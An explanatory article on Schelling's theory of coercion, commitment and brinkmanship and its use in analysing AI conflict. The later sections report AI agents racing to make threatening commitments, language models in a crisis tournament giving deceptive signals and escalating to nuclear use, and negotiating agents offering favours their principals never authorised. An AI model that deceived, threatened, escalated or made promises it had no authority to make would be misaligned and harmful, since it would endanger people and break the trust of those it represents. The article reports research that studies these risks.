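# Schelling's Arms and Influence (1966) and its use in the analysis of AI conflict

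## What the book argues: the power to hurt and two kinds of threat

*Arms and Influence* (Yale University Press, 1966) is a book by the American economist Thomas Schelling about how states use military power to bargain. Schelling's central claim is that in the nuclear age armed force matters more for what it can threaten than for what it can seize, and that one can work out the logic of threats, such as who has to move first, what makes a threat believable, and what the other side needs to know. Strategists and political scientists still use the book's vocabulary. Writers on artificial intelligence also use it to think about AI agents that bargain with each other, language models playing through international crises, and states that might sabotage one another's AI projects.

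Schelling came to the study of war from trade and aid negotiations. According to *Some Like it Cold* (Sent, 2006), he worked on the Marshall Plan in Paris, received a Harvard doctorate in 1951, spent two years at the White House, and then went to Yale and Harvard, with a full-time year in 1958–59 at RAND, a think tank funded mainly by the US Air Force. In 2005 he shared the Nobel Prize in economics with Robert Aumann for using game theory to explain conflict and cooperation, though he wrote with very little mathematics.

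Many of the ideas in *Arms and Influence* go back to Schelling's earlier book, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). One of its chapters is titled "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", his phrase for a threat that the threatener does not fully control whether to carry out. The Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 took place between the two books, and Schelling was close to the people handling both. He ran crisis games for the Pentagon, which the blog Arms Control Wonk (2017) dates from September 1961 to October 1963. Attorney General Robert Kennedy was the most senior player. The political scientist Robert Jervis, a former protégé, recalls that a paper by Schelling on Berlin went into President Kennedy's weekend reading, and that much of the first draft of *Arms and Influence* was a top secret government report (Jervis (2016), in *Thomas C. Schelling*).

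### Brute force and coercion

The opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes brute force from coercion. An army uses brute force when it takes, holds or destroys something directly, without needing the opponent to comply. It uses coercion when it threatens harm that the opponent can avoid by choosing to comply.

A contest of brute force depends on how strong each army is relative to the other, and the two sides cannot both win. By contrast, two countries may each be able to hurt the other terribly, and the enemy's suffering does little to lessen one's own (p. 3). The power to hurt also works best when held in reserve, because the victim acts to avoid harm still to come.

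Brute force and coercion often differ as much in purpose as in the weapon used. Schelling writes that hunting down Comanches to exterminate them was brute force, while raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion, though the two might have looked much the same to the victims (p. 5). The distinction also depends on the level at which decisions are made. To Londoners in 1940 the German bombs were pure pain, but to Churchill they were a cause of late trains and frightened workers, and a few casualties were not going to change his decisions (p. 8).

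Coercion can get things that brute force cannot. An army can expel, seize or kill without its victims' help, but to make an opponent withdraw, pay or sign an agreement, it has to influence his choices. Schelling's example is the "come-along" hold, which hurts until the prisoner uses his own legs to walk to jail (p. 8). Nuclear retaliation is an extreme case, because killing a hundred million Soviet citizens would do nothing to stop a Soviet attack already under way. The threat of it is useful only before the attack (pp. 7–8).

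Coercion works only if several conditions hold at once (pp. 3–4). The coercer must know what the victim values, and the victim must have something to lose. A threat of damage cannot coerce a flood or an unmanned vehicle, because neither has anything to lose. The victim must know what conduct will bring on the harm and what will avert it. He also needs an assurance, stated or implied, that the harm will not come if he complies. Finally, the two sides' interests cannot be wholly opposed. Coercion would fail if the coercer enjoyed the victim's pain more than his obedience, because he would simply inflict it, or if the victim found obedience worse than the pain, because he would accept the pain.

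Schelling puts all this in words, but a line of algebra captures most of it. Let *c* be what compliance costs the victim and *h* the harm threatened. Let *p* be the probability, in the victim's eyes, that the harm comes if he refuses, and *q* the probability that it comes even if he complies. He does better to give in when

*c* < (*p* − *q*) × *h*

A believable threat raises *p*, and a believable assurance lowers *q*. If the victim thinks the harm is equally likely whether or not he complies, the right-hand side is zero and no threat, however large, will persuade him.

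### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence is a threat meant to keep an opponent from starting something. In 1966, English had no settled word for a threat meant to make an opponent do something, or stop what he is already doing. In the second chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling considers "intimidation" and "compulsion" but chooses "compellence", which he says "is the best I can do" (p. 71).

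Schelling illustrates the difference between the two kinds of threat with two cars. A driver who parks across the road deters the next one, because they collide only if the second driver chooses to ram him. Making the parked driver move is harder. The second driver achieves little by announcing that he will ram the parked car, since both men know that he can still brake. He has to be going too fast to stop while the parked driver still has time to get out of the way (p. 70). This is impossible if a car takes longer to start than to stop, because by the time the second driver can no longer stop, it is too late for the parked driver to move.

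Because a deterrent threat leaves the first move to the opponent, the side making it can wait indefinitely, like the parked driver, and would prefer to. A compellent threat needs a deadline, or the opponent can keep putting off compliance, but a deadline that is too short makes compliance impossible (p. 72). A compellent demand is also usually less clear. It was clear what the Western garrison in Berlin was there to resist. But if NATO had moved to relieve Budapest in 1956, hoping that Soviet troops would give way, Soviet leaders could not have known whether the advance would stop at the city, at the Hungarian border or somewhere beyond it (pp. 73–74).

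That vagueness weakens the assurance. A sentry who threatens to shoot a man if he takes another step implies that he will spare him if he stands still, and each hour without a shot makes this more believable. A demand to go back a mile comes with no proof that a demand for a second mile will not follow (pp. 74–75). The problem may be worst for the powerful. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, which includes a survey experiment on how US citizens respond to a hypothetical dispute with China, argues that greater power makes a state's threats more believable and its assurances less so, which in the notation above means that it raises both *p* and *q*.

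The two kinds of threat also differ in what the threatener must endure. He can use a tripwire to threaten an explosion that would kill everyone, himself included, because the explosion never happens if the threat works. Compellence often means starting the punishment and continuing it until the opponent acts, so the threatener must be able to bear it for that long (p. 70). He must also be able to stop it, or the opponent gains nothing by giving in. Schelling's example of a poor match between punishment and demand came from the news. A six-week bombing campaign against North Vietnam was to end once the Vietcong had been quiet for six months (p. 76).

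Schelling did not think the line between deterrence and compellence was sharp. A demand that an opponent stop flying over one's territory is perfectly clear, but it still raises the compellent problems of timing and initiative (p. 77). A blockade can have some of the advantages of deterrence. When Kennedy sent the fleet to "quarantine" Cuba in October 1962, the ships took up position and Moscow had about two days to decide whether its steamers should seek a collision.

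### Is compelling harder than deterring?

Schelling's reasoning implies that compelling a state to act is harder than deterring it, and for decades most scholars accepted this without much evidence. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, built a dataset to help test it. He looked for cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something material and threatened force if it refused. He excluded threats between states already at war, threats against rebels and other non-state groups, and cases in which a state first seized what it wanted and then warned the owner not to take it back. The dataset contains 210 episodes. For each, he recorded separately whether the target complied and whether the challenger got its way by force, so the 1990 ultimatum to Iraq over Kuwait counts as a failed threat, although the war that followed succeeded.

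Targets complied in full in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41.4 percent. Sechser compares this with two studies of threats meant to protect third countries. Paul Huth found that deterrence worked about 59 percent of the time, and Vesna Danilovic found that it worked 50 percent of the time. Biddle's *Coercion Theory* (2020) reports that Alexander Downes, in a review of five studies, found an even lower success rate for compellence, about 35 percent.

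The gap is in the direction Schelling would expect, but Sechser rightly calls the conclusion tentative. When no attack follows a deterrent threat, the threat may have prevented one, or the other side may never have planned one. Critics of the deterrence data say that counting cases where no attack was planned inflates the number of successes. But datasets also omit some of the most effective deterrent threats, because nobody has to state them. The data on compellent threats are selective too, since states choose when to make demands and some targets may yield before anyone threatens them. These selection effects could account for much of the gap of nine to eighteen points, or they could be hiding a larger one.

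In Sechser's dataset, challengers who mobilised troops or made some other show of force got full compliance half the time, against one time in eight for those who did not. This fits Schelling's view that a compellent threat has to be in motion before anyone believes it. He seems to have been too strict about deadlines, since Sechser finds that explicit ones are rare because leaders like to keep their options open. Challengers that outspent their targets on arms did worse than those that did not (36 percent against 60), which suggests that strength is not all that matters. Strong states may have trouble convincing targets that they will stop at one demand, though they may also simply demand more.

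Nuclear weapons ought to be the hardest test of the power to hurt. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of a 2017 book, Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann used the same data with a stricter rule, counting a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time and others 32 percent. After they controlled for the stakes, the conventional balance and similar factors, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and they still found no nuclear advantage. They argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing anything, and that a state trying to change the status quo rarely has enough at stake to make nuclear punishment believable. Leaders could in principle overcome this problem through brinkmanship, deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster, but few did.

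Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states pick harder fights, which could have explained their result. They found that 51 percent of nuclear challengers' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent of other challengers' demands. The result also held in a model that jointly estimates how likely a state is to make a threat and how likely the threat is to work.

Matthew Kroenig, Hans Noel and Miriam Krieger had already interpreted the same dataset differently in *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (Good Authority, 2014). They agreed that success rates since 1945 hardly differ (10 of 49 threats by nuclear states, 16 of 69 by others). But nuclear states made compellent threats about once in every 1,000 opportunities and other states once in 16,000, so nuclear states had far more successes per opportunity. Nuclear states also tend to be large powers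 with widespread interests, however, which may explain why they make threats more often. When Sechser and Fuhrmann adjusted for the causes of crises, nuclear states were no more likely than others to make compellent threats.

Downes and Charles Glaser think both camps count the wrong threats, because most threats by nuclear-armed states are not nuclear threats. In *Compelling with the Bomb?* (2024), a draft of the article they published in 2026 as *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, they find only ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945, 30 percent of which succeeded. They also take the selection argument further than the others do, arguing that states that expect to lose a confrontation tend to get out early. Those still in it are therefore well matched in capability and commitment, and neither factor then predicts who will give way. The exception is a threat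 the target did not expect, as with Japan in 1945. If they are right, a success rate is weak evidence for or against Schelling's theory, because the factors he said matter have already helped decide who stays in the crisis.

### The Vietnam criticism

Sechser and Fuhrmann list the American demand in 1964 that North Vietnam stop supporting the Viet Cong as a failure. The main charge against the book concerns what the United States did next. In a 2005 article, excerpted by History News Network as *Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling's little-known role in the Vietnam War*, the journalist Fred Kaplan says that President Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, adopted Schelling's concept when they looked for ways to step up military action against the North.

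Schelling's link to the Vietnam War was John McNaughton, a friend from the Marshall Plan years. Schelling had recommended him for a Pentagon job, and he became one of McNamara's closest advisers on the war. According to Sent, McNaughton asked Schelling what kind of bombing would send Hanoi the right signal, and Schelling had no good answer, except that the campaign should not last more than a few weeks. Operation Rolling Thunder began in March 1965, with Washington releasing a few targets at a time. Johnson ended it on October 31, 1968, convinced that air power could not win the war. Schelling resigned as a government consultant in 1970 to protest the invasion of Cambodia, but Sent faults him for never apologising for his part in the war.

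Jervis disputes this causal account. He writes that Johnson limited the bombing mainly to avoid an international outcry and Chinese intervention. Declassified records, he adds, show that Johnson lacked confidence and thought in cruder terms than Schelling did. If Johnson trusted anything, it was that the United States was the stronger side. The timing also slightly weakens the case for Schelling's influence, because the book appeared a year after the bombing began. Any influence must have come through his earlier work and his friends. The campaign lasted more than three years and ignored the one piece of firm advice Schelling seems to have given.

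Rolling Thunder also looks flawed by the book's own conditions for coercion. Biddle stresses that Schelling presented coercion as difficult even for the side with most of the leverage. She describes the war as coercion in reverse, in which Hanoi made victory require greater sacrifices than Americans would accept.

That defends Schelling against blame for the policy better than it defends his theory. A hostile review in New Left Review singled out his description of the American strikes after the 1964 Gulf of Tonkin incident as a message that Hanoi and Beijing would receive "with high fidelity". The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, which argues that critics exaggerate his role in the war, identifies this confidence as the mistake. Force sends ambiguous messages, and a bombing campaign may strengthen some factions within a government. *Coercion and Provocation* reports survey experiments in which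 threats and force stiffened resolve, apparently for reasons of honour, vengeance and reputation. If so, a threat can raise *c*, the cost of complying, as well as the expected cost of refusing, and a coercer who increases the pressure cannot be sure which will grow faster.

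## Commitment, and why AI agents might race to commit first

A threat works better when the victim thinks the threatener is more likely to carry it out (this likelihood is the *p* in the inequality above). In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observes that nobody doubts that federal troops would defend California, but he has heard Frenchmen doubt whether the United States would fire its missiles for France (p. 35). A nuclear war over France could destroy American cities, so Soviet leaders might expect a president to reconsider when the moment came. Schelling's remedy is commitment, which means visibly giving up one's own options so that others will believe the threat.

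### Burned bridges and the last clear chance

An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat. An enemy who expected it to run now has to decide whether to attack soldiers who can only fight (p. 43). Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, put himself in this position when he moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island off the mainland that he could hardly have evacuated under attack. The move also committed the United States, which would probably have had to rescue him.

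Schelling borrows a term from accident law to explain why this works. Before a collision there is often a period when only one party can still prevent it, and the law holds the party with this "last clear chance" responsible. In strategy, when both sides dread a collision, the advantage often goes to the side that leaves the last clear chance to the other (pp. 44–45). An opponent who sees that you have an easy way out will expect you to take it, so Schelling thought the 1960s Defense Department's wish for as many options as possible was sensible only up to a point.

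The 12,000 Allied troops in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but Schelling writes that they could die in a way that guaranteed the fighting would not end there (p. 47). Governments can also stake their reputation on a response, as Congress did with a 1955 resolution on defending Formosa (Taiwan), but doing this for every small territory would weaken the promise (p. 51). Governments can't easily back out of a commitment, because one that a speech could cancel would have been worthless from the start (p. 65).

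Opponents can wear a commitment down without openly defying it. Schelling's example is a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades about, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight (pp. 66–67). States do the same when they send a plane over a border, call it a mistake if anyone objects, and go a little further if nobody does. No single step seems worth a war. Vague commitments are the easiest to wear down. The West had a clear commitment to hold West Berlin and an unclear one to the city as a whole, so when the Wall went up, the West could decide that it had no duty to knock the Wall down (p. 48). One defence is to react harshly to a minor step now and then, so that the other side cannot be sure which steps are safe (p. 68).

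### Irrational and automatic threats

If unpredictable harshness helps, being or seeming fully rational is not always an advantage. In Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who supplies bombs to anarchists walks freely past the London police because he carries explosives and keeps his hand on the detonator (p. 37). He is safe as long as the police believe he would blow himself up. A government known for weighing consequences has trouble making such a threat believable, because its opponents can weigh the same consequences. Irrationality can also protect the target of a threat, since there is little point in threatening someone who cannot understand the threat or cannot control himself (p. 38).

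A government can make a threat more credible, even when carrying it out would be irrational, by making the response automatic. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks into Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and his colleagues repeated the word (p. 39). On 22 October 1962 Kennedy similarly threatened full retaliation against the Soviet Union if anyone launched a nuclear missile from Cuba against any country in the Western hemisphere. This probably contradicted his policy of proportionate response. Schelling still found the threat "not entirely incredible", partly because announcing it must have made such a response somewhat more likely (pp. 40–41).

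Schelling did not want the United States to rely on such performances. If a government really could leave itself no choice, and its opponent understood this and could control himself, doing so would not even be crazy. But the opponent would probably expect the government to find some way of giving him one more chance (pp. 42–43).

In *Delegating Destruction*, circulated in 2025 as *Out of the Loop Again*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether handing the launch decision to a computer would make a nuclear threat more believable. They cite *Arms and Influence* and compare automated launch to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of Chicken. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as Dead Hand, during the Cold War. If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker.

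Their respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin would make the final decision to launch himself. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Russia has switched it on.

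In the first study, in September 2023, 800 members of the British public each read one of the two versions. Those who read about the automated system rated Russia about 12 percentage points more likely to carry out its threat. They were also more reluctant to defy Putin, and 20 percent strongly opposed doing so, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group. A second study, with about 1,060 people, dropped the sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more believable, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

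The third study, of 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024, produced the opposite pattern. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions, yet they were about nine points less likely to support defying the automated threat. This is odd if automation works by making threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates with a computer in charge, or thought it easier to justify giving way to an unprecedented threat. Each MP also read both versions, which may have encouraged some to answer them differently, although some research suggests that such designs are sound.

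The experiments also skip the hardest step, which is convincing an adversary that the system is on, because respondents were told that it was. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), a shorter article about the study, Schwartz and Horowitz accept that a real government would be very unlikely to show its enemies the source code and would have good reason to bluff. They call the effects meaningful but modest.

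### A game of Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose each driver gets 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, he loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses 10.

A driver who throws out his steering wheel in full view wins, because the other would rather lose 1 than 10. The trouble starts when neither can see whether the other has already done it. Let *r* be the probability that the other driver has bound himself to go straight, and assume that otherwise he will yield. The expected results are then

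binding oneself: (1 − *r*) × 1 − *r* × 10 = 1 − 11*r*

yielding: (1 − *r*) × 0 − *r* × 1 = −*r*

Binding oneself is better when 1 − 11*r* is greater than −*r*, which happens when *r* is below 10 percent. If drivers bind themselves less often than that, each gains by doing it more, and if they bind themselves more often, each gains by doing it less. The rate therefore settles at 10 percent, and two drivers who bind themselves at that rate crash 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. Each loses 0.1 per game on average, though both would get 0 if they always yielded.

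If each driver loses *K* in a crash instead of 10, the threshold is 1/*K* and the drivers crash with probability 1/*K*². Worse crashes should therefore be much rarer, provided each driver correctly estimates the chance that the other will bind himself. If the loss is 10 and each driver puts that chance at 5 percent, both will bind themselves and they will crash every time.

### The commitment races problem

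In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, argued in an online post that advanced AI agents could get caught in "commitment races", in which each gains by binding itself before the others do, even if that means thinking less first. The post does not cite Schelling, but it uses his reasoning when it describes drivers in a game of chicken who throw out their steering wheels so that the other driver has to swerve. His name appears in the comments, in the term "Schelling point", which means an obvious solution that people can settle on without talking.

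Kokotajlo considers agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and cowards because, once someone else has made a believable threat, giving in usually has better consequences than resisting. Reputation normally limits this among people, since a child who hands over his lunch money today can expect to lose it again tomorrow. But when the stakes are high enough, or reputation matters too little, the agent that commits first can largely control what the other does. An agent commits first in this sense if it binds itself before learning what the other has done, even if the other acted earlier.

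He expects AI to make the problem worse. A person who swears lifelong revenge may change his mind, but an AI that can modify itself could rewrite its code so that it never does. Other agents may also find such a commitment easier to believe. Some AIs may be hard to retaliate against, which would give them less reason to avoid making threats. The agents would do better collectively if they all learned more before committing, but each one gains by committing early, when it knows less.

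Even commitments meant to discourage bullying could end badly. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies heavily but disagree about what bullying is. One counts any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. That solution is the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other AI uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

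The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions can be far apart, as a made-up example shows. Suppose B can have its maximum of 10 as long as A takes no more than 5, and each further unit for A, up to 10, reduces B's payoff by two. The Nash solution gives A 5 and B 10, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 6.7. If A has committed to fight unless it gets 6.7, and B has committed to fight unless it gets 10, neither can back down when they meet.

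The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, describes a simpler case. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource before either can verify what the other has done. An AI could make its demand lapse if the other AI has made an incompatible one, but this may not help, because visibly giving way invites others to demand more.

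One commenter objected that a commitment is useless unless the other side sees it, so a driver can protect himself by wearing a blindfold. This resembles Schelling's point about the man who cannot understand a threat. Kokotajlo answered that refusing to look is a kind of commitment to act on one's guess about the other driver, so two drivers who guess wrong can still crash.

### Would smarter agents avoid the race?

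Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, replied that only agents that respond foolishly to commitments would race. He uses a game in which two players divide $10. Suppose he thinks $5 each is fair, and the other player demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing if he refuses. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player can then expect slightly less than

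$6 × 5/6 = $5

and gains nothing by demanding more than the fair share. The same rule works for any larger demand *d* if he accepts with a probability just under 5/*d*. Committing earlier does not help the other player, because the rule takes no account of who committed first. A disagreement about fairness also need not mean certain war, since a player who sincerely thinks $6 is fair will still get a deal about five times in six.

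The rule costs the player money when he faces a $6 demand, because he would get $4 by always accepting but gets about $3.33 on average by following the rule. An agent that weighs only the consequences from that point on would therefore always accept. The rule benefits the player only if others foresee it when they choose their demands.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has developed decision theories for AI, doubted that this generalises. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai wrote that he did not know how to turn that into a general theory of how to decide. Dai had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and others seemed to have got stuck at the same point. He thought it plausible that the best anyone can do is to try to win the race as cleverly as possible, or to mix racing with trading. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic problem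 he did not know how to resolve.

Kokotajlo accepted much of Yudkowsky's argument. An agent that turns down unfair offers even when this leaves it worse off is not a pure consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense, and he expects truly rational agents to cope well. But he worries about the AIs that people will actually build. Under standard theories of rational choice, an agent should make the best response to what others do, and an AI might absorb this idea from its designers or its surroundings while it is still too immature to see the danger.

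In a later comment, Kokotajlo was fairly hopeful. He argued that real agents start out with habits and norms that protect them from exploitation, and that trying to bully such agents mostly leads to fights. Dai, less reassured, pointed out that people often give in to threats, even empty ones, and that AIs that learn from people may do the same. Kokotajlo replied that societies mostly function anyway, though he still considered the risk unacceptably high.

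A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), argued that agents need not rush to commit, because each can settle its demands before it looks at the other's. If both also set penalties in proportion to how far their demands overlap, a small overlap causes only a small loss. In the post's example, two sides that each claim 51 percent of a pie end up with 47 percent each. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent might still do better by yielding to an opponent that had committed without foreseeing that the agent would yield. In that case, committing early and without thought could still win.

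### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach leaves the agents' demands unchanged and tries to make a clash less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. Its main attraction is that the agents do not need to agree on a fair split.

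One version uses a surrogate goal. Suppose B might threaten to destroy something A values. A can start to care about something harmless and respond to threats against it exactly as it would to the real ones. If the harmless threat is easier for B to carry out, B will prefer it. A is as likely to give in as before, but if it refuses, carrying out the threat does less damage.

In a second version, agents write programs that renegotiate when their demands clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs bargaining over what values to give a successor. One demands 50 percent and the other demands 80, and the AI demanding 80 will set off a doomsday device if they fail to agree. With renegotiation, their demands stay the same, but they fight without the device. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) worked out conditions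 under which each agent would choose such a program for itself, assuming that the agents can read each other's source code precisely.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, propose a method that would work for the two drivers above. The drivers agree beforehand to choose their moves in writing instead of on the road. If both write "straight", they both yield on the road and each pays an outsider 10. This is what each would have lost in a crash, so each has the same reasons as before to choose straight or yield, but nobody crashes. An outsider who expects this to happen 1 percent of the time should pay up to 0.2 in advance for the right to collect 20. If the drivers split that 0.2, each gets back the 0.1 they lose on average.

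The scheme requires binding joint agreements, losses that the drivers can turn into payments, and an outsider who cannot influence the game. The drivers must also have made no other commitments before they sell the bet. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks surrogate goals, too, may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment. An agent that commits to a demand too early could therefore lose access to these remedies, as well as the chance to think before committing.

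If several safe improvements are available, the agents also have to bargain over which to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that letting players pay each other tends to make that bargaining harder, because it gives them more to divide. Agents that expect failed bargaining to do less harm may also demand more, which may lead others to refuse to take part.

It is also unclear how well AI agents will be able to verify each other's commitments. *Conditional Recall* (2025), a paper on commitment devices that does cite Schelling, notes that an agent may be unable to fully inspect another's code, and that the code can change after inspection. Transparency can also cause problems. According to research reviewed in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), agents that can simulate each other may gain new ways to make threats, and language models have both cooperated and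 deceived in games where they can read each other's programs.

Current AI agents already make promises they have no authority to make. In *Trilemma* (2026), a study in which agents negotiated on behalf of employees over who would take on a task, 31 of 180 agents offered the other side a favour, such as a review or just "I owe you one". None of the employees who would have owed these favours had authorised them. The offers almost never changed the outcome, and the other agent cited one as a reason for taking the task in only one run.

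## Shared risk: brinkmanship in the book and in crises played by AI models

Governments can rarely bind themselves to start a nuclear war, and nobody would believe a president who threatened to start one over an access road to Berlin. In the book's third chapter, *The Manipulation of Risk*, Schelling explains that a state can still threaten nuclear war by creating a risk that one will start unintentionally (pp. 92–109).

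The opponent only has to think that two frightened governments, with poor information and armed forces close together, might lose control of events, even if he thinks neither would choose war. Schelling's main example is the blockade of Cuba in 1962. Either side would have stopped short of a step that plainly led to general war, but each could do things that made war a little more likely. Schelling calls the crisis a contest in risk taking, in which the moves would have made no sense if they were certain to lead to war or completely safe.

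Schelling compares brinkmanship to two climbers tied together. Neither can frighten the other by walking up to the edge on firm ground, since neither would jump, but either can do so on loose ground in a strong wind, because he might slip and pull them both down. A small war can create the same kind of shared risk. Troops too few to win may still be worth sending if the fighting raises the chance of a larger war that neither side wants.

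### Chess with a die

Schelling changes the rules of chess to show the difference between certain and uncertain disaster. He adds a fourth outcome, "disaster", which leaves both players worse off than if they had lost. The game ends in disaster when one player's queen and the other's knight are both across the centre line. Good players never let this happen. Once one player has crossed, the other stays back, because crossing would mean causing the disaster deliberately.

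Then Schelling brings in a die. When a queen and an opposing knight have both crossed, the referee rolls, and a one means disaster. On any other number play goes on, and he rolls again after each move until one of the pieces withdraws. Now it can make sense to cross second, because the player who does so is accepting only a 1/6 chance of disaster and the other player may be the one who retreats. The chance of disaster after *n* rolls is

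1 − (5/6)ⁿ

which is 17 percent after one roll, 31 percent after two and 42 percent after three.

How much risk should a player accept? Let *W* be the value of winning, *Y* the value of yielding and *D* the value of disaster, and let *r* be the total chance of disaster. Suppose the other player will give way if disaster does not come first. Holding out is then better than yielding when

(1 − *r*) × *W* + *r* × *D* > *Y*

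or, rearranged, when

*r* < (*W* − *Y*) / (*W* − *D*)

With illustrative payoffs of 10 for winning, 0 for yielding and −40 for disaster, the limit is 10/50, or 20 percent, so a player can accept one roll but not two. If the payoff for disaster were −90, the limit would be 10 percent and even one roll would be too many. The player would then need a die with more sides, which is why brinkmanship over a nuclear war has to use small risks.

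The limit protects a player less than it seems to, because he applies it to each roll separately. If he survives one roll, the next carries another 17 percent risk, still below his limit of 20 percent, so he should stay if he thinks one more roll will make the other player retreat. Two players who reason this way can run a total risk that neither would have accepted at the start. They stay because each hopes the other will give up first. If each knew the other's limit, the player with the lower limit would withdraw at once and the referee would never roll.

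Applying the theory of brinkmanship to a real crisis means guessing the payoffs and the odds. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath write in *The Cuban missile crisis as a dynamic chicken game* that most game theorists understand brinkmanship intuitively but rarely write down a model of a particular crisis, let alone put numbers into it.

### What machines change

Schelling's players cannot control the die, but they know that it has six sides. A machine might be too predictable for brinkmanship or not predictable enough. Kenneth Payne's 2019 essay *AI Arms and Influence* begins with a self-driving concept car from Jaguar Land Rover that has cartoon-like eyes above its bumper. The car detects pedestrians with sensors and will stop if one steps out, but the eyes are meant to make pedestrians less sure that it will. If everyone knew that such cars always stop, people would walk into the road in front of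 them. A perfectly controlled machine removes the risk that brinkmanship relies on to frighten an opponent.

Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London, then imagines a "Universal Schelling Machine", a military AI that can escalate a conflict by itself. An owner who turns it on and cannot intervene afterwards has left something to chance, especially since nobody can see clearly how a modern AI system reaches its decisions. Payne thinks this uncertainty should make both sides more careful. But once both have turned their machines on, neither owner can back down, and the machines lack the fear that might make a person do so. He compares this situation to two cars speeding towards each other without steering wheels.

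Opacity also makes it hard to apply the limit worked out above. An owner who cannot tell whether his machine adds a 2 or a 30 percent risk of war may take on far more risk than he would knowingly accept. An opponent who underestimates the risk has little reason to give way. Unpredictability therefore helps the threatener only if both sides have some idea of how much risk it adds.

Threats may also be aimed at machines. Schelling's unmanned vehicle comes from a passage in *The Diplomacy of Violence* about drivers who compete for space on the road (pp. 4–5). An empty vehicle in 1966 had nothing to lose, and it also could not detect danger or get out of the way. The Jaguar can detect the pedestrian and stop, and it gives way because its designers made it protect her. Whether a military AI would give way to a shared risk likewise depends on whether its objectives count the damage as a loss. If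 they don't, the threat has to influence the AI's owner, who may no longer be able to intervene.

### Payne's tournament

Payne (2026) later studied how language models behave in a crisis, in a February paper with the same title as the essay, *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers modelled on the Cold War rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced these models with newer ones.

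On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intended action, the signal, and secretly chose a real one, which could be different. They chose from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. A side won outright if it gained enough territory. Otherwise, the side ahead at the end won. The game also had something close to Schelling's die, since any action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 percent chance of moving one to three steps up the ladder by accident, and only the side that had acted learned that it was an accident.

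The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each level. Each model played 14 sides because a game against its own copy counts twice.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

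Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 the most. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons as one of the six sides it played and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight games. In a game over mineral rights, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that it would have no later turn to recover, and won with a limited nuclear strike. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games against other models without a deadline, but only two of six with one.

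A deadline might matter because yielding could then mean final defeat. If yielding is worth −30 instead of 0, the acceptable risk under the formula rises from 20 percent to 80 in the example. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios from those without. In one, Payne told the models that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation, and in another that defeat would end their nation's independence. He acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

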